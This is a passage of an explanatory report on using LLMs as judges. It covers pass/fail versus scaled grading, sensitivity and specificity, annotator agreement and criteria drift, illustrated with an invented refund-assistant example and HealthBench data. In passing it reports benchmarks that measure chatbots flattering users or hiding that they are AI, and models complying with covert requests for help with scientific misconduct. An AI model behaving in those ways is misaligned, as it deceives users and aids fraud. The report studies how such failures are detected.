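# Using LLMs as judges of model outputs: pass/fail labels, annotator agreement and borderline examples

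## What an LLM judge is and how an evaluation with one is put together

An LLM judge consists of a large language model (LLM) and a prompt with instructions and examples for grading an AI system's outputs. It takes the place of a human reader and answers a single question about each output, called the criterion, such as whether a reply to a customer promises something the company's policy does not allow. Developers use judges to compare versions of a product, monitor a deployed system for failures and test whether a model behaves safely.

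The term "LLM-as-a-judge" is sometimes used more broadly than this. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes models that evaluate other models' text from models that annotate text from other sources, such as news articles or survey answers. Much of the statistics applies to both, but this report uses "judge" only for a model that evaluates other models' text.

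### Why a program is often not enough

A program can grade many outputs without an LLM judge. For example, it can run tests to check a bug fix, or compare an answer about a company's third-quarter revenue with the correct figure. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer doesn't match the pattern the programmer expected.

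Open-ended text almost never matches a fixed pattern. A shop's assistant can turn down a refund request in many acceptable ways. It can also wrongly promise a refund without using any word a programmer thought to search for, as in "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket". Somebody therefore has to read the reply. People do this best, but they are slow and expensive, and a busy system produces more text in an hour than a team can read in a month. A language model reads fast enough, but according to the guide, its verdicts can vary from run to run, and the evaluator has to calibrate it against human graders.

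Most real evaluations mix the methods. The guide sketches one for an agent that handles a frustrated customer's refund. Code checks that the ticket is closed, that the refund went through, that the amount was no more than 100 and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up. This division seems right, because a judge can only add errors on a question that a line of code can settle.

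### What the judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains the criterion, the input the AI system received and the output to grade. It may also contain a reference answer, or source material that the output should be consistent with. The judge returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. The verdict can be a score, say from 1 to 10, or a pass/fail label, which is easier to act on.

The optional material in the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a public collection of answers in which human annotators had marked the errors. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs, unsurprisingly,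 since the reply is fluent and declines to guess. When the prompt included the passages, the same judge flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues then measured the effect of giving judges the source, using a benchmark with a label for each claim. They scored each judge by averaging the share of flawed items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

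A reference answer helps less reliably. It helped on questions with one right answer, but on news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed most of the improvement the article had produced. The prompt for a criterion about refund policy therefore has to include the policy. Standard judge templates have no place for it, according to the same study.

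### Grading one output or comparing two

An evaluator can show the judge one output and ask whether it meets the criterion (single-output or "pointwise" grading), or show it two outputs for the same input and ask which is better (pairwise comparison). Both formats date back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which also gave the LLM-as-a-judge method its name.

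MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay and maths. It was written because the benchmarks of the day, built largely from questions with short checkable answers, could not distinguish the chat assistants that users liked from the raw models that they did not. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's leading model, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

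These figures became the standard argument for LLM judges, but they exclude all ties, which makes agreement look higher both between GPT-4 and humans and among humans. Without ties, chance alone gives 50% agreement. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans on 66% of first-turn votes and humans agreed with each other on 63%, where chance gives 33%. The models are long obsolete and the percentages are out of date, but the comparison Zheng and colleagues made is still the right one, because a judge's agreement with people means little unless we know how well people agree with each other.

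Pairwise comparison picks up small differences that separate grades miss, and its results change less when the evaluator switches judge models. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so six models make 15 pairs and 26 models make 325. A comparison also doesn't show whether either output is acceptable, since one reply still wins when both promise a forbidden refund.

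To measure how often a system fails, an evaluator needs single-output grading, which is the subject from here on. This format is also more common in healthcare, where 42 of the 49 studies reviewed in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) graded outputs one at a time and 7 compared pairs.

### How widely evaluators use judges

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, went through 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Before 2023 fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, which put judges ahead of human evaluation at 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human evaluation. (To read so many papers the team itself used language models, as annotators, and did check them: on whether a paper used a judge, the models' combined answer matched the human one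 for 95% of a sample of 110.)

Companies also run judges on live traffic. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 judges at MagicSchool, whose AI products for schools handle millions of messages a month. The judges check for failures in student safety, tone, teaching value and output structure.

Safety evaluations rely heavily on LLM judges. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces such an evaluation to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The answers inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy and with which safeguards, so a judge's mistakes can affect both.

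*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage people to treat them as human or to depend on them. It uses 969 opening messages, which are either real messages from a public archive of ChatGPT conversations or rewrites of them. Each message has a list of behaviours that a reply might show, such as flattery or failing to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Claude Opus 4.6 decides whether the reply shows each behaviour, making 3,147 checks for each of 26 models, or about 82,000 in total. The lowest violation rate was 13.8%, for xAI's Grok-4.7.

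Since Anthropic makes both the judge and some of the models under test, Huang and colleagues repeated the grading with judges from OpenAI and Google. The ranking of the models hardly changed (a rank correlation of at least 0.96, where 1 means the same order). This is good evidence for the ranking but much weaker evidence for the 13.8% failure rate, because three judges can all be too lenient, or all too strict, and still put the models in the same order. Checking the failure rate itself requires human labels, and the team also compared its judge with human annotators.

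For *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) sent 1,350 prompts, most of them requests for help with scientific misconduct, to 16 models and collected 21,600 replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each reply to a misconduct request as compliance or refusal. Three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 replies. Agreement between GPT-5.5 and the human consensus was 0.857 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Pairs of humans scored between 0.852 and 0.894, so the judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another. This gives some support to the main finding, that models failed to refuse 71.7% of the most covertly worded requests.

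### The order of work

To set up an evaluation with an LLM judge, the evaluator first chooses a criterion. At least two people then label each output in a sample by hand, and the evaluator measures how well they agree. If they agree poorly, the criterion is not ready for an LLM to apply. According to Anthropic's guide, two experts working separately should reach the same pass/fail verdict. Next, the evaluator writes the judge's prompt, adds a few graded outputs as examples (few-shot examples), and revises the prompt until the verdicts match the human labels well enough. The judge then grades a fresh batch of labelled outputs that were not used to write the prompt, which shows how often it wrongly passes or wrongly fails an output. Finally, the judge grades the large set of unlabelled outputs, and the evaluator reports a pass rate corrected for those errors.

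*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers use judges and finds that they typically check validity last: they choose the cases and criteria, build and tune the judge, score everything, then report how well the scores correlate with some reference. Hamel Husain's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, drawn from work with more than 30 companies, starts with human labels. A domain expert passes or fails real outputs and writes a critique of each, and the critiques later serve as examples in the judge's prompt. This takes more work at the start. The argument for it is that experts often cannot fully state their criterion until they have applied it, so a prompt written before then is based on a guess.

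### A worked example: the refund assistant

The following example and its numbers are invented. An online shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds. The shop's policy allows refunds on unused goods within 30 days of delivery. Under the evaluation's criterion, a reply fails if it promises something the policy does not allow, and passes otherwise. Rude or useless replies can therefore pass, since those faults would need separate criteria.

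Suppose a customer asks for a refund 41 days after delivery. The reply "I'm sorry, the 30-day period has ended" passes, and "I've approved your refund" fails. "Leave it with me, I'll get this sorted for you" is a boundary case because a small change in wording would change its label, and two careful readers may well disagree about it.

The shop draws 300 replies at random from its logs. Two people label each reply separately and then resolve any disagreements, so each reply ends up with one human reference label. The first 100 replies form the development set. The person writing the judge's prompt can study these, tune the wording on them and use some of them as examples in the prompt. The other 200 form the test set, which is used only to measure the finished judge. If someone reads the judge's mistakes on the test set and edits the prompt to fix them, the test set has become development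 data, and the shop needs newly labelled replies for an unbiased measurement.

On the test set, the judge's verdicts and the human labels fall into a two-by-two table:

| | Human label: pass | Human label: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 144 | 8 | 152 |
| **Judge: fail** | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Two rates summarise it. Sensitivity is the share of outputs passed by humans that the judge also passes, here 144/160 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of outputs failed by humans that the judge also fails, here 32/40 = 0.80. (Papers that treat a failure as the thing to detect use the two names the other way round.)

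Both rates are necessary because the two errors have different consequences. Reviewers waste time on the 16 sound replies that the judge failed, while the 8 bad promises that it passed reach customers. Overall accuracy hides this difference because it counts both errors equally. It can also make a judge look better than it is. This judge is right on 176 of 200 replies, or 88%, but one that passed every reply unread would score 80%, with a specificity of zero.

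The share of a judge's flags that are correct also depends on how many of the outputs are bad. In the table, 32 of the 48 replies that the judge failed are real failures. If the same judge, with the same two rates, graded 10,000 replies of which only 100 were bad, it would catch 80 of the bad ones and also fail 990 good ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms. MagicSchool had a severe form of this problem. According to *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, only 0.6% of its judges' flags were correct before the company changed the judges' set-up, compared with 49% afterwards.

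The errors also shift the pass rate. The judge passed 152 of the 200 test replies, or 76%, while the humans passed 80%. For the thousands of replies that nobody has labelled, the shop has only the judge's pass rate, so it must use the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity to estimate how many humans would pass.

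## Why judges are often asked for pass or fail instead of a score

The refund shop asks its judge for pass or fail. A score from 1 to 5 looks more informative because it separates a slightly careless reply from a flagrantly wrong one. Hamel Husain makes the best-known case against scores in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* and again in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), an answer on hamel.dev. Most of the case is about how people behave when they label, and that part is persuasive. Husain also claims that scales need larger samples, which is false as a general rule.

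### Husain's arguments

Teams that ask for a rating from 1 to 5 rarely write down what separates a 3 from a 4, so each rater uses their own definition. For example, one reader might give the borderline reply "Leave it with me, I'll get this sorted for you" a 3 because it is vague, while another gives it a 2 because the customer will now expect money. They may agree entirely about the reply and differ only in how they use the scale.

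Language models have some of the same trouble. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use long-term memories, tested scales of 5 to 10 points with three judge models on 30 samples. All three judges gave the same score to 40% of the samples on the 5-point scale and to 13% on the 10-point scale. This drop exaggerates the problem, since judges are less likely to match exactly when they have more scores to choose from. Relative to the length of the scale, the spread between judges grew only from 0.073 to 0.088.

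Husain also complains that raters choose the middle of a scale to avoid hard decisions. LLM judges do something similar. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges with human markers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1000. The judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth.

A middling score also leaves it unclear what to do. Someone must eventually decide whether a 3 is good enough, which turns the score into a pass or fail, and that person often hasn't read the replies. If the evaluation is meant to trigger an action, such as sending a reply to a human reviewer, it makes sense for the expert who reads the reply to decide whether it passes.

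Husain's best argument is that a forced decision makes the expert state the standard. To pass or fail the output "Leave it with me", the expert has to settle whether an implied promise counts as a promise. If the expert could write down a 3 instead, they wouldn't have to settle this, and the criterion would stay vague for the judge too. This benefit comes from the labelling, so it remains even if the team later gives the judge a scale. The drawback is that the expert must also choose when both verdicts are defensible.

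### Instacart's experience

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, came to prefer binary labels to finer scales after trying both. Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* describes LACE (LLM-Assisted Chatbot Evaluation), which grades whole conversations between customers and the company's support chatbot. LACE has true/false criteria under five headings: query understanding, answer correctness, chat efficiency, client satisfaction and compliance. It adds up the results to give each conversation a total. In Instacart's experiments, true/false verdicts were more consistent than scores on finer scales such as 1 to 10, matched human judgement better and took less work on the prompt.

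Wu gives no figures for that comparison, so it is practitioners' testimony rather than a measurement. Wu is more specific about which criteria worked. LACE's best set-up is a debate in which one model plays a critical customer and attacks the chatbot's replies, another defends them and a third decides. It was almost always right about professionalism, and over 90% accurate on criteria that require knowledge of the business. (For instance, if a customer mentions that the shopper's card was declined, the chatbot has to know that Instacart's shoppers pay with company cards.) It did worst on conciseness, because people disagree about it and the models favored shorter answers than people did, so Instacart kept that criterion only as a rough signal. Using a binary label evidently does not make up for the lack of an agreed standard.

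### Whether scales need larger samples

Detecting a difference takes a smaller sample with an accurate scale than with binary labels, although Husain writes that a scale requires a larger one.

If the quality of replies follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), an evaluator who records only whether each reply lies above the old median needs about 1.6 times as many replies to measure a small shift in mean quality as one with exact scores. With exact scores for n replies, the estimated mean has variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of quality. With pass/fail labels, the measured pass rate has variance 0.25/n. The curve has height 0.399/σ at the old median, so if a new version of the assistant shifts the mean by a small amount d, the pass rate changes by 0.399d/σ. Converting the pass rate back into an estimate of the mean gives a variance of (0.25/0.399²) × σ²/n, which is 1.57σ²/n.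 The exact factor is π/2, so the labels keep 2/π, or 64%, of the information about the shift.

For example, take a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 390 scored replies per version, or about 620 pass/fail labels per version. The loss grows as the line moves away from the median:

| Pass rate | Information kept by a pass/fail label | Replies needed, relative to exact scores |
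|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 22% | 4.5 times |
| 99% | 7% | 14 times |

Adding a few more levels removes most of this loss. With the cut-offs in the best places, three levels keep 81% of the information, five keep 92% and ten keep 98%. Even in theory, then, a 10-point scale is only slightly better than a 5-point one.

So far we have assumed exact scores, but a real judge's scores are noisy. Their reliability is the share of their variation that reflects real differences in quality. Scores with a reliability of 0.5 carry half the information of exact scores. Perfect pass/fail labels that split the outputs at the median carry about 64% of that information, so they are more informative than scores with a reliability below 0.64.

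A judge's pass/fail labels also contain errors. The refund judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, so any change in the true pass rate appears in its labels at 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 of its actual size. If half of the replies are good and the judge's errors fall at random, its labels keep about 32% of the information. A score would keep more if its reliability were above about 0.32.

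Converting a noisy score to pass or fail afterwards loses detail without removing the noise. Asking for binary labels reduces noise only if the judge answers a yes/no question more reliably than it assigns a score. Husain and Wu both believe it does, but arithmetic cannot establish this.

Pass/fail labels also work better than scores when a change makes some replies fail but barely affects the scores of the rest. Suppose scores run from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a new version turns 4 in every 100 good replies, each scored 4, into forbidden promises scored 1. The average falls by only 0.12, and detecting that takes about 1,090 scored replies per version. If the failure rate has risen from 1% to 5%, about 280 correct pass/fail labels per version are enough. The shop needs to detect this kind of change because its decisions depend on how many bad promises reach customers, which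 an average score of 4.1 does not reveal.

### How judges behave on a scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of scale affects agreement between people and models. Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored the same 150 items on three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100). The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each. Some tasks had fairly definite answers, such as how similar two sentences are, while others were open-ended, such as how good a summary is.

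Li and colleagues used intraclass correlation to compare average human scores with average model scores. This measure equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical, and it falls both when raters order the items differently and when one is consistently harsher. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The 0–5 scale did only slightly better than 0–100, and it was not the best for every task. The 0–100 scale did best for sentence similarity, and the 0–10 scale did best for answers to MT-Bench questions.

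This experiment varied only the number at the top of the scale. Raters could use fractions, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the number of possible grades was not limited by the scale. People sometimes cite such results against pass/fail labels, but the experiment did not include a two-point scale.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about noise. On the 0–5 scale, the average of the six models had a reliability of 0.969 for sentence similarity, 0.632 for MT-Bench answers and 0.573 for summaries. The standard formula for estimating a single model's reliability from that of the average gives about 0.84, 0.22 and 0.18. A single model's score should therefore beat even perfect pass/fail labels for sentence similarity, but for MT-Bench answers and summaries its reliability is below both break-even points, 0.64 and 0.32.

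Those low figures are somewhat pessimistic. They count differences in strictness between judge models as noise, but these differences cancel out when a single judge compares two versions of a product. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that reliability also depends on how much the graded outputs differ, so the same judge looks less reliable on similar outputs.

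A second weakness of scores is that they depend on the numeric range in the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen ranges and converted all the scores to a 0–100 scale. On the twelve ranges other than 0–5, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points, the most that rounding to whole points on a 0–5 scale can explain.

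Unusual ranges such as 0.74 to 1.48 caused the most problems, but ordinary ones caused them too. On an instruction-following benchmark, moving from 0–5 to 0–10 shifted 20% of the scores by more than 10 points. The effect was larger on tasks that call for judgement than on tasks with checkable answers. An average of 4.2 out of 5 is therefore not equivalent to 8.4 out of 10, even from the same judge.

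Current models can still make some use of a fine scale. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, then compared the ratings with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people. After all scores were converted to a 1–7 scale, the typical error was 0.44 points with the finer scales (0–1 with decimals, and 0–100) and 0.55 with the coarser ones (1 to 7, and −3 to 3). Part of this gain arises simply because a whole number can't match a human average such as 4.3. Rating a single sentence is also much easier than grading a customer-service conversation.

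Older models made less use of the extra points on a scale. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark, ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4 graded answers out of 10, but its scores formed only three distinct groups (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10) when compared with human scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a 5-point scale improved reliability modestly and a 7-point scale gave no consistent further gain. This matches the theoretical figures above, which show most of the benefit by the fifth level.

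An evaluator who keeps a scale can correct part of the judge's error with a small calibration set of outputs scored by both people and the judge. A line fitted to these pairs of scores converts the judge's scores into estimates of human scores. On the ENEM essays, a separate line for each judge would spread out the compressed scores and correct for strictness, which ranged from 30 points too generous to 189 points too harsh. The line cannot remove noise. If the judge gives the same score to two essays that people would score differently, the converted scores will still be equal.

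A judge's strictness also affects pass/fail labels. In another experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, the ten models labelled 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answers provided. Their labels were right 96.5% of the time on average, but this figure is inflated because most of the reference labels came from near-unanimous verdicts of the judges themselves. Wrong answers that the judge passed made up 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Accuracy hardly changed, but the different mix of errors would change the bias in the reported pass rate.

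### Direct comparisons of labels and scores

A fair comparison of pass/fail labels and scores would have one judge grade the same outputs on the same criterion twice, once in each format, and check both sets of grades against human judgments. Instacart may have done this, but it published no numbers. Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026 also change something besides the format.

*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) concerns the practical exams in which medical students interview simulated patients. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini agreed moderately with human examiners on the exam's checklists (an intraclass correlation of 0.41 over 67 dialogues, and 0.85 on stations that involved only a patient). It agreed poorly with people on 1–5 ratings of how natural and fluent the dialogue was. But the human raters did not agree with each other either (intraclass correlations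 between −0.13 and 0.13), so the judge had no stable human opinion to match in any format.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on the actions of AI agents, recommends letting judges answer 0, 0.5 or 1 instead of using binary labels. Merging the three levels into two produced a ranking of the judges that was uncorrelated with the original. However, the merger counted every 0.5 as a correct verdict, and GPT-5.4, which gave 0.5 to 28.2% of the records, gained 11.9 percentage points as a result. This is a good reason not to convert hedged verdicts into binary ones afterward, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would have answered if it had been forced to choose.

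The largest reported advantage for yes/no questions comes from *RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research paper that compared two ways of grading a personal health assistant's advice. One judge scored replies against general principles, and the other answered whichever of more than 100 yes/no questions were relevant to the case. The intraclass correlation with a panel of six experts was 0.291 for the first judge and 0.876 for the second. Physicians had helped write the questions and tied them to medical references, though, so the second judge also had much more expert knowledge to work with. The result supports breaking quality into specific checks, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the yes/no format and how much from better questions.

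### Adding up yes/no checks: HealthBench

A checklist produces a graded score from yes/no judgments. Husain suggests listing the facts an answer should contain and counting how many are present, instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5. A score of 4 out of 5 then means that one listed fact is missing, and the developer can see which one.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this idea on a large scale. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the model under test must answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. The answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive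 points available.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia, a bleeding disorder, has falling blood pressure and a joint bleed that will not stop. The answer being judged recommends intravenous fluids and replacement of the missing clotting factor, but it gives no dose and does not say to call for emergency help.

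| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which Ravichandran and colleagues' version of the scoring rule raises to zero.

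The weights let an answer's merits make up for its faults. If the same answer had included the dose, it would have scored 5/25 = 0.20 while still omitting the call for help. ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 clinical cases, limits this by giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. This denies partial credit to poor answers but does not single out a fatal fault. A fault that is unacceptable whatever else the reply does well, such as making a promise the shop forbids, needs its own pass/fail label outside the sum.

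### How HealthBench's grader compares with physicians

HealthBench includes a test of its own grader, for which physicians judged whether answers met specific criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion. Usually two physicians judged each combination, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

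The main measure is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The F1 score for "met", for example, combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it marks as "met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, about as good as physicians' agreement with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) tried a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians.

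Matching physicians in this sense is a weaker achievement than it sounds. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, break down the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors:

| | Both physicians: no errors | Physicians disagree | Both physicians: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1: no errors** | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| **GPT-4.1: errors** | 221 | 208 | 205 |

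Kaul and Khurshid object that the data contain no correct answers independent of physicians' opinions. The three raters all agree in 66.2% of cases, but the counts would be the same whether GPT-4.1 were right only in those cases or in every case.

When both physicians in the table agree, their shared verdict can serve as the human reference label. GPT-4.1 passed 3,175 of the 3,396 answers that both physicians passed, a sensitivity of 0.93. It failed only 205 of the 451 answers in which both found an error, a specificity of 0.45. Both physicians may have been mistaken about some of those 451 answers, but missing more than half of them is a serious weakness in a grader of medical accuracy.

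Even with a checklist, some models grade more strictly than others. Compared with GPT-4.1, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on the 34 criteria that HealthBench shares across conversations. MeditronFO therefore concludes that no single correction can make the two graders' scores comparable. On ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Switching graders there changed the models' absolute scores more than their ranking.

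*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* recommends measuring how often the judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects on each line of a checklist. This is feasible for a ten-line checklist but not for HealthBench, which has tens of thousands of criteria. The physicians' judgements cover only the 34 shared criteria, so the 0.709 is not direct evidence of the judge's reliability on the rest.

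With a longer list of criteria, a summed score can count the same fault several times. Instacart found that its judge often failed a conversation on several related criteria when only one was clearly violated. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve an LLM's evaluations. A short list of separate faults that somebody would act on is easier to defend than a long list of everything a good answer might contain.

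### When a scale or a comparison is the better choice

A scale is useful when the quality being judged comes in degrees and a decision depends on the degree. PersistBench uses a 5-point scale for two kinds of harm whose severity matters, and a 3-point scale for whether a model made good use of a memory. A scale also helps when the passing threshold is undecided or when users of the results need different thresholds, because an evaluator can change the threshold without grading everything again.

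In either case, the prompt should describe each point in words, and a scale with more than five points is seldom worth the effort. *CQA-Eval* (2025), which studied how experts grade long answers to clinical questions, merged its five points into three because the finer distinctions added variability but no value. Average scores are comparable only when they come from the same judge using the same scale.

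Pairwise comparison is useful for choosing between two versions that both pass nearly everything, because a judge that reads both replies side by side can still pick the better one. At a pass rate of 99%, binary labels keep only 7% of the information about a general shift in quality, so detecting an improvement would take a very large sample.

The refund shop might well use more than one format. It needs pass/fail labels for forbidden promises because each promise costs the shop money and the manager wants to count them. If it later tests two versions of the assistant that differ mainly in tone, it can show the judge pairs of replies and ask which reply in each pair a customer would prefer.

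## Collecting human labels and measuring how far annotators agree

The refund shop needs labels from people whichever format it chooses, and it should find out how well those people agree before it writes the judge's prompt. Suppose two careful readers both know the policy but disagree about whether "Leave it with me, I'll get this sorted for you" should pass. A judge that fails the reply will match only one of them. Rewording the prompt can't fix this, because the shop hasn't decided what the right answer is.

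Disagreement among people also predicts disagreement between people and models. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared labels from three language models with those of human annotators on four datasets. The strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how much the annotators had disagreed among themselves about the text. This is partly arithmetic, since when people split evenly on a text, any label contradicts half of them. A poor match between a judge and human labels may therefore be due to disagreement among the annotators.

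### Labelling in rounds

The annotators need written guidelines before they start. For the refund assistant, one page can hold the criterion, the policy and a few labelled replies, each with a sentence of reasoning. It should also list what to ignore when labelling, such as rudeness.

Two people then label the same replies separately, without discussing them or seeing each other's labels, because agreement reached in conversation may only show that one person persuaded the other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how models reply to users who dispute an answer. One expert labelled 320 replies, and another labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the LLM judge's. They agreed on whether the model had apologised in 97% of these replies, but on whether it had maintained, softened, dropped or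 replaced its original claim in only 69%. Much of this disagreement was about how far the model had backed down. Merging the four categories into two (claim kept or claim dropped) raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.54 to 0.67.

The annotators next look for the causes of their disagreements. Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, lists several: ambiguous criteria, missing context, too few examples, labels that combine several concepts, and questions on which reasonable people differ. The remedy depends on the cause. If one annotator failed a reply for its tone, the criterion needs to be clearer in the guidelines. If one couldn't see the delivery date, it needs to be added to the labelling screen. If they disagree about implied promises, someone has to make a rule about them.

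The annotators then try the revised guidelines on a fresh batch, because on the old one they would remember their earlier decisions and agree more even if the new wording were no clearer. Discussion can also raise agreement in this way, so the evaluator calculates it from the labels given beforehand. Arize suggests using 30 to 50 outputs for the early rounds and fixing the test set only when the criterion is stable. The refund shop can run these rounds on its 100 development replies. Both annotators then label the 200 test replies with the finished guidelines and settle their remaining disagreements afterwards.

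Annotators also need enough time. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measures of agreement, warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. For example, two hurried annotators might agree perfectly because both fail any reply containing the words "I've approved".

### How criteria change as people read outputs

Guidelines usually change after the first batch is labeled. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks. EvalGen uses GPT-4 to propose criteria and to write several candidate checks for each one, either as program code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs thumbs up or thumbs down. For each criterion, the tool selects the check that best matches these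 grades.

Nine practitioners experienced in building LLM products each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. In the standard task, they graded outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had extracted up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". The models used are now obsolete, but the finding is about how people grade.

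Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, but EvalGen only let them do so by starting a new round. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the entities were. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into plain "Nike" and became unsure what the rule against hashtags should cover. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Several people wanted to go back and change earlier grades. One instead twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with previous grades.

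Early labels may therefore follow a different standard from later ones, even if they all come from one person. A judge whose prompt takes its examples from the first 20 labels could learn a criterion that the annotator has since abandoned. Shankar and colleagues suggest that people reassess outputs after changing a criterion. A new version of the AI system can also lead people to change their criteria again by producing new kinds of output.

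The study is small, and its design probably encouraged drift. Participants had to judge every criterion with a single thumbs up or down, which three of them found difficult, so a team that labels one criterion at a time may see less drift. Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs, but 40-minute sessions are too short to tell.

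The relaxed rule about proper nouns also shows how people may lower their standard to match what the model usually produces. The refund shop can guard against this by checking each change to its guidelines against the policy. For example, it shouldn't start passing answers that hint at refunds after 41 days just because the assistant often gives them.

### Labelling before seeing the judge's verdict

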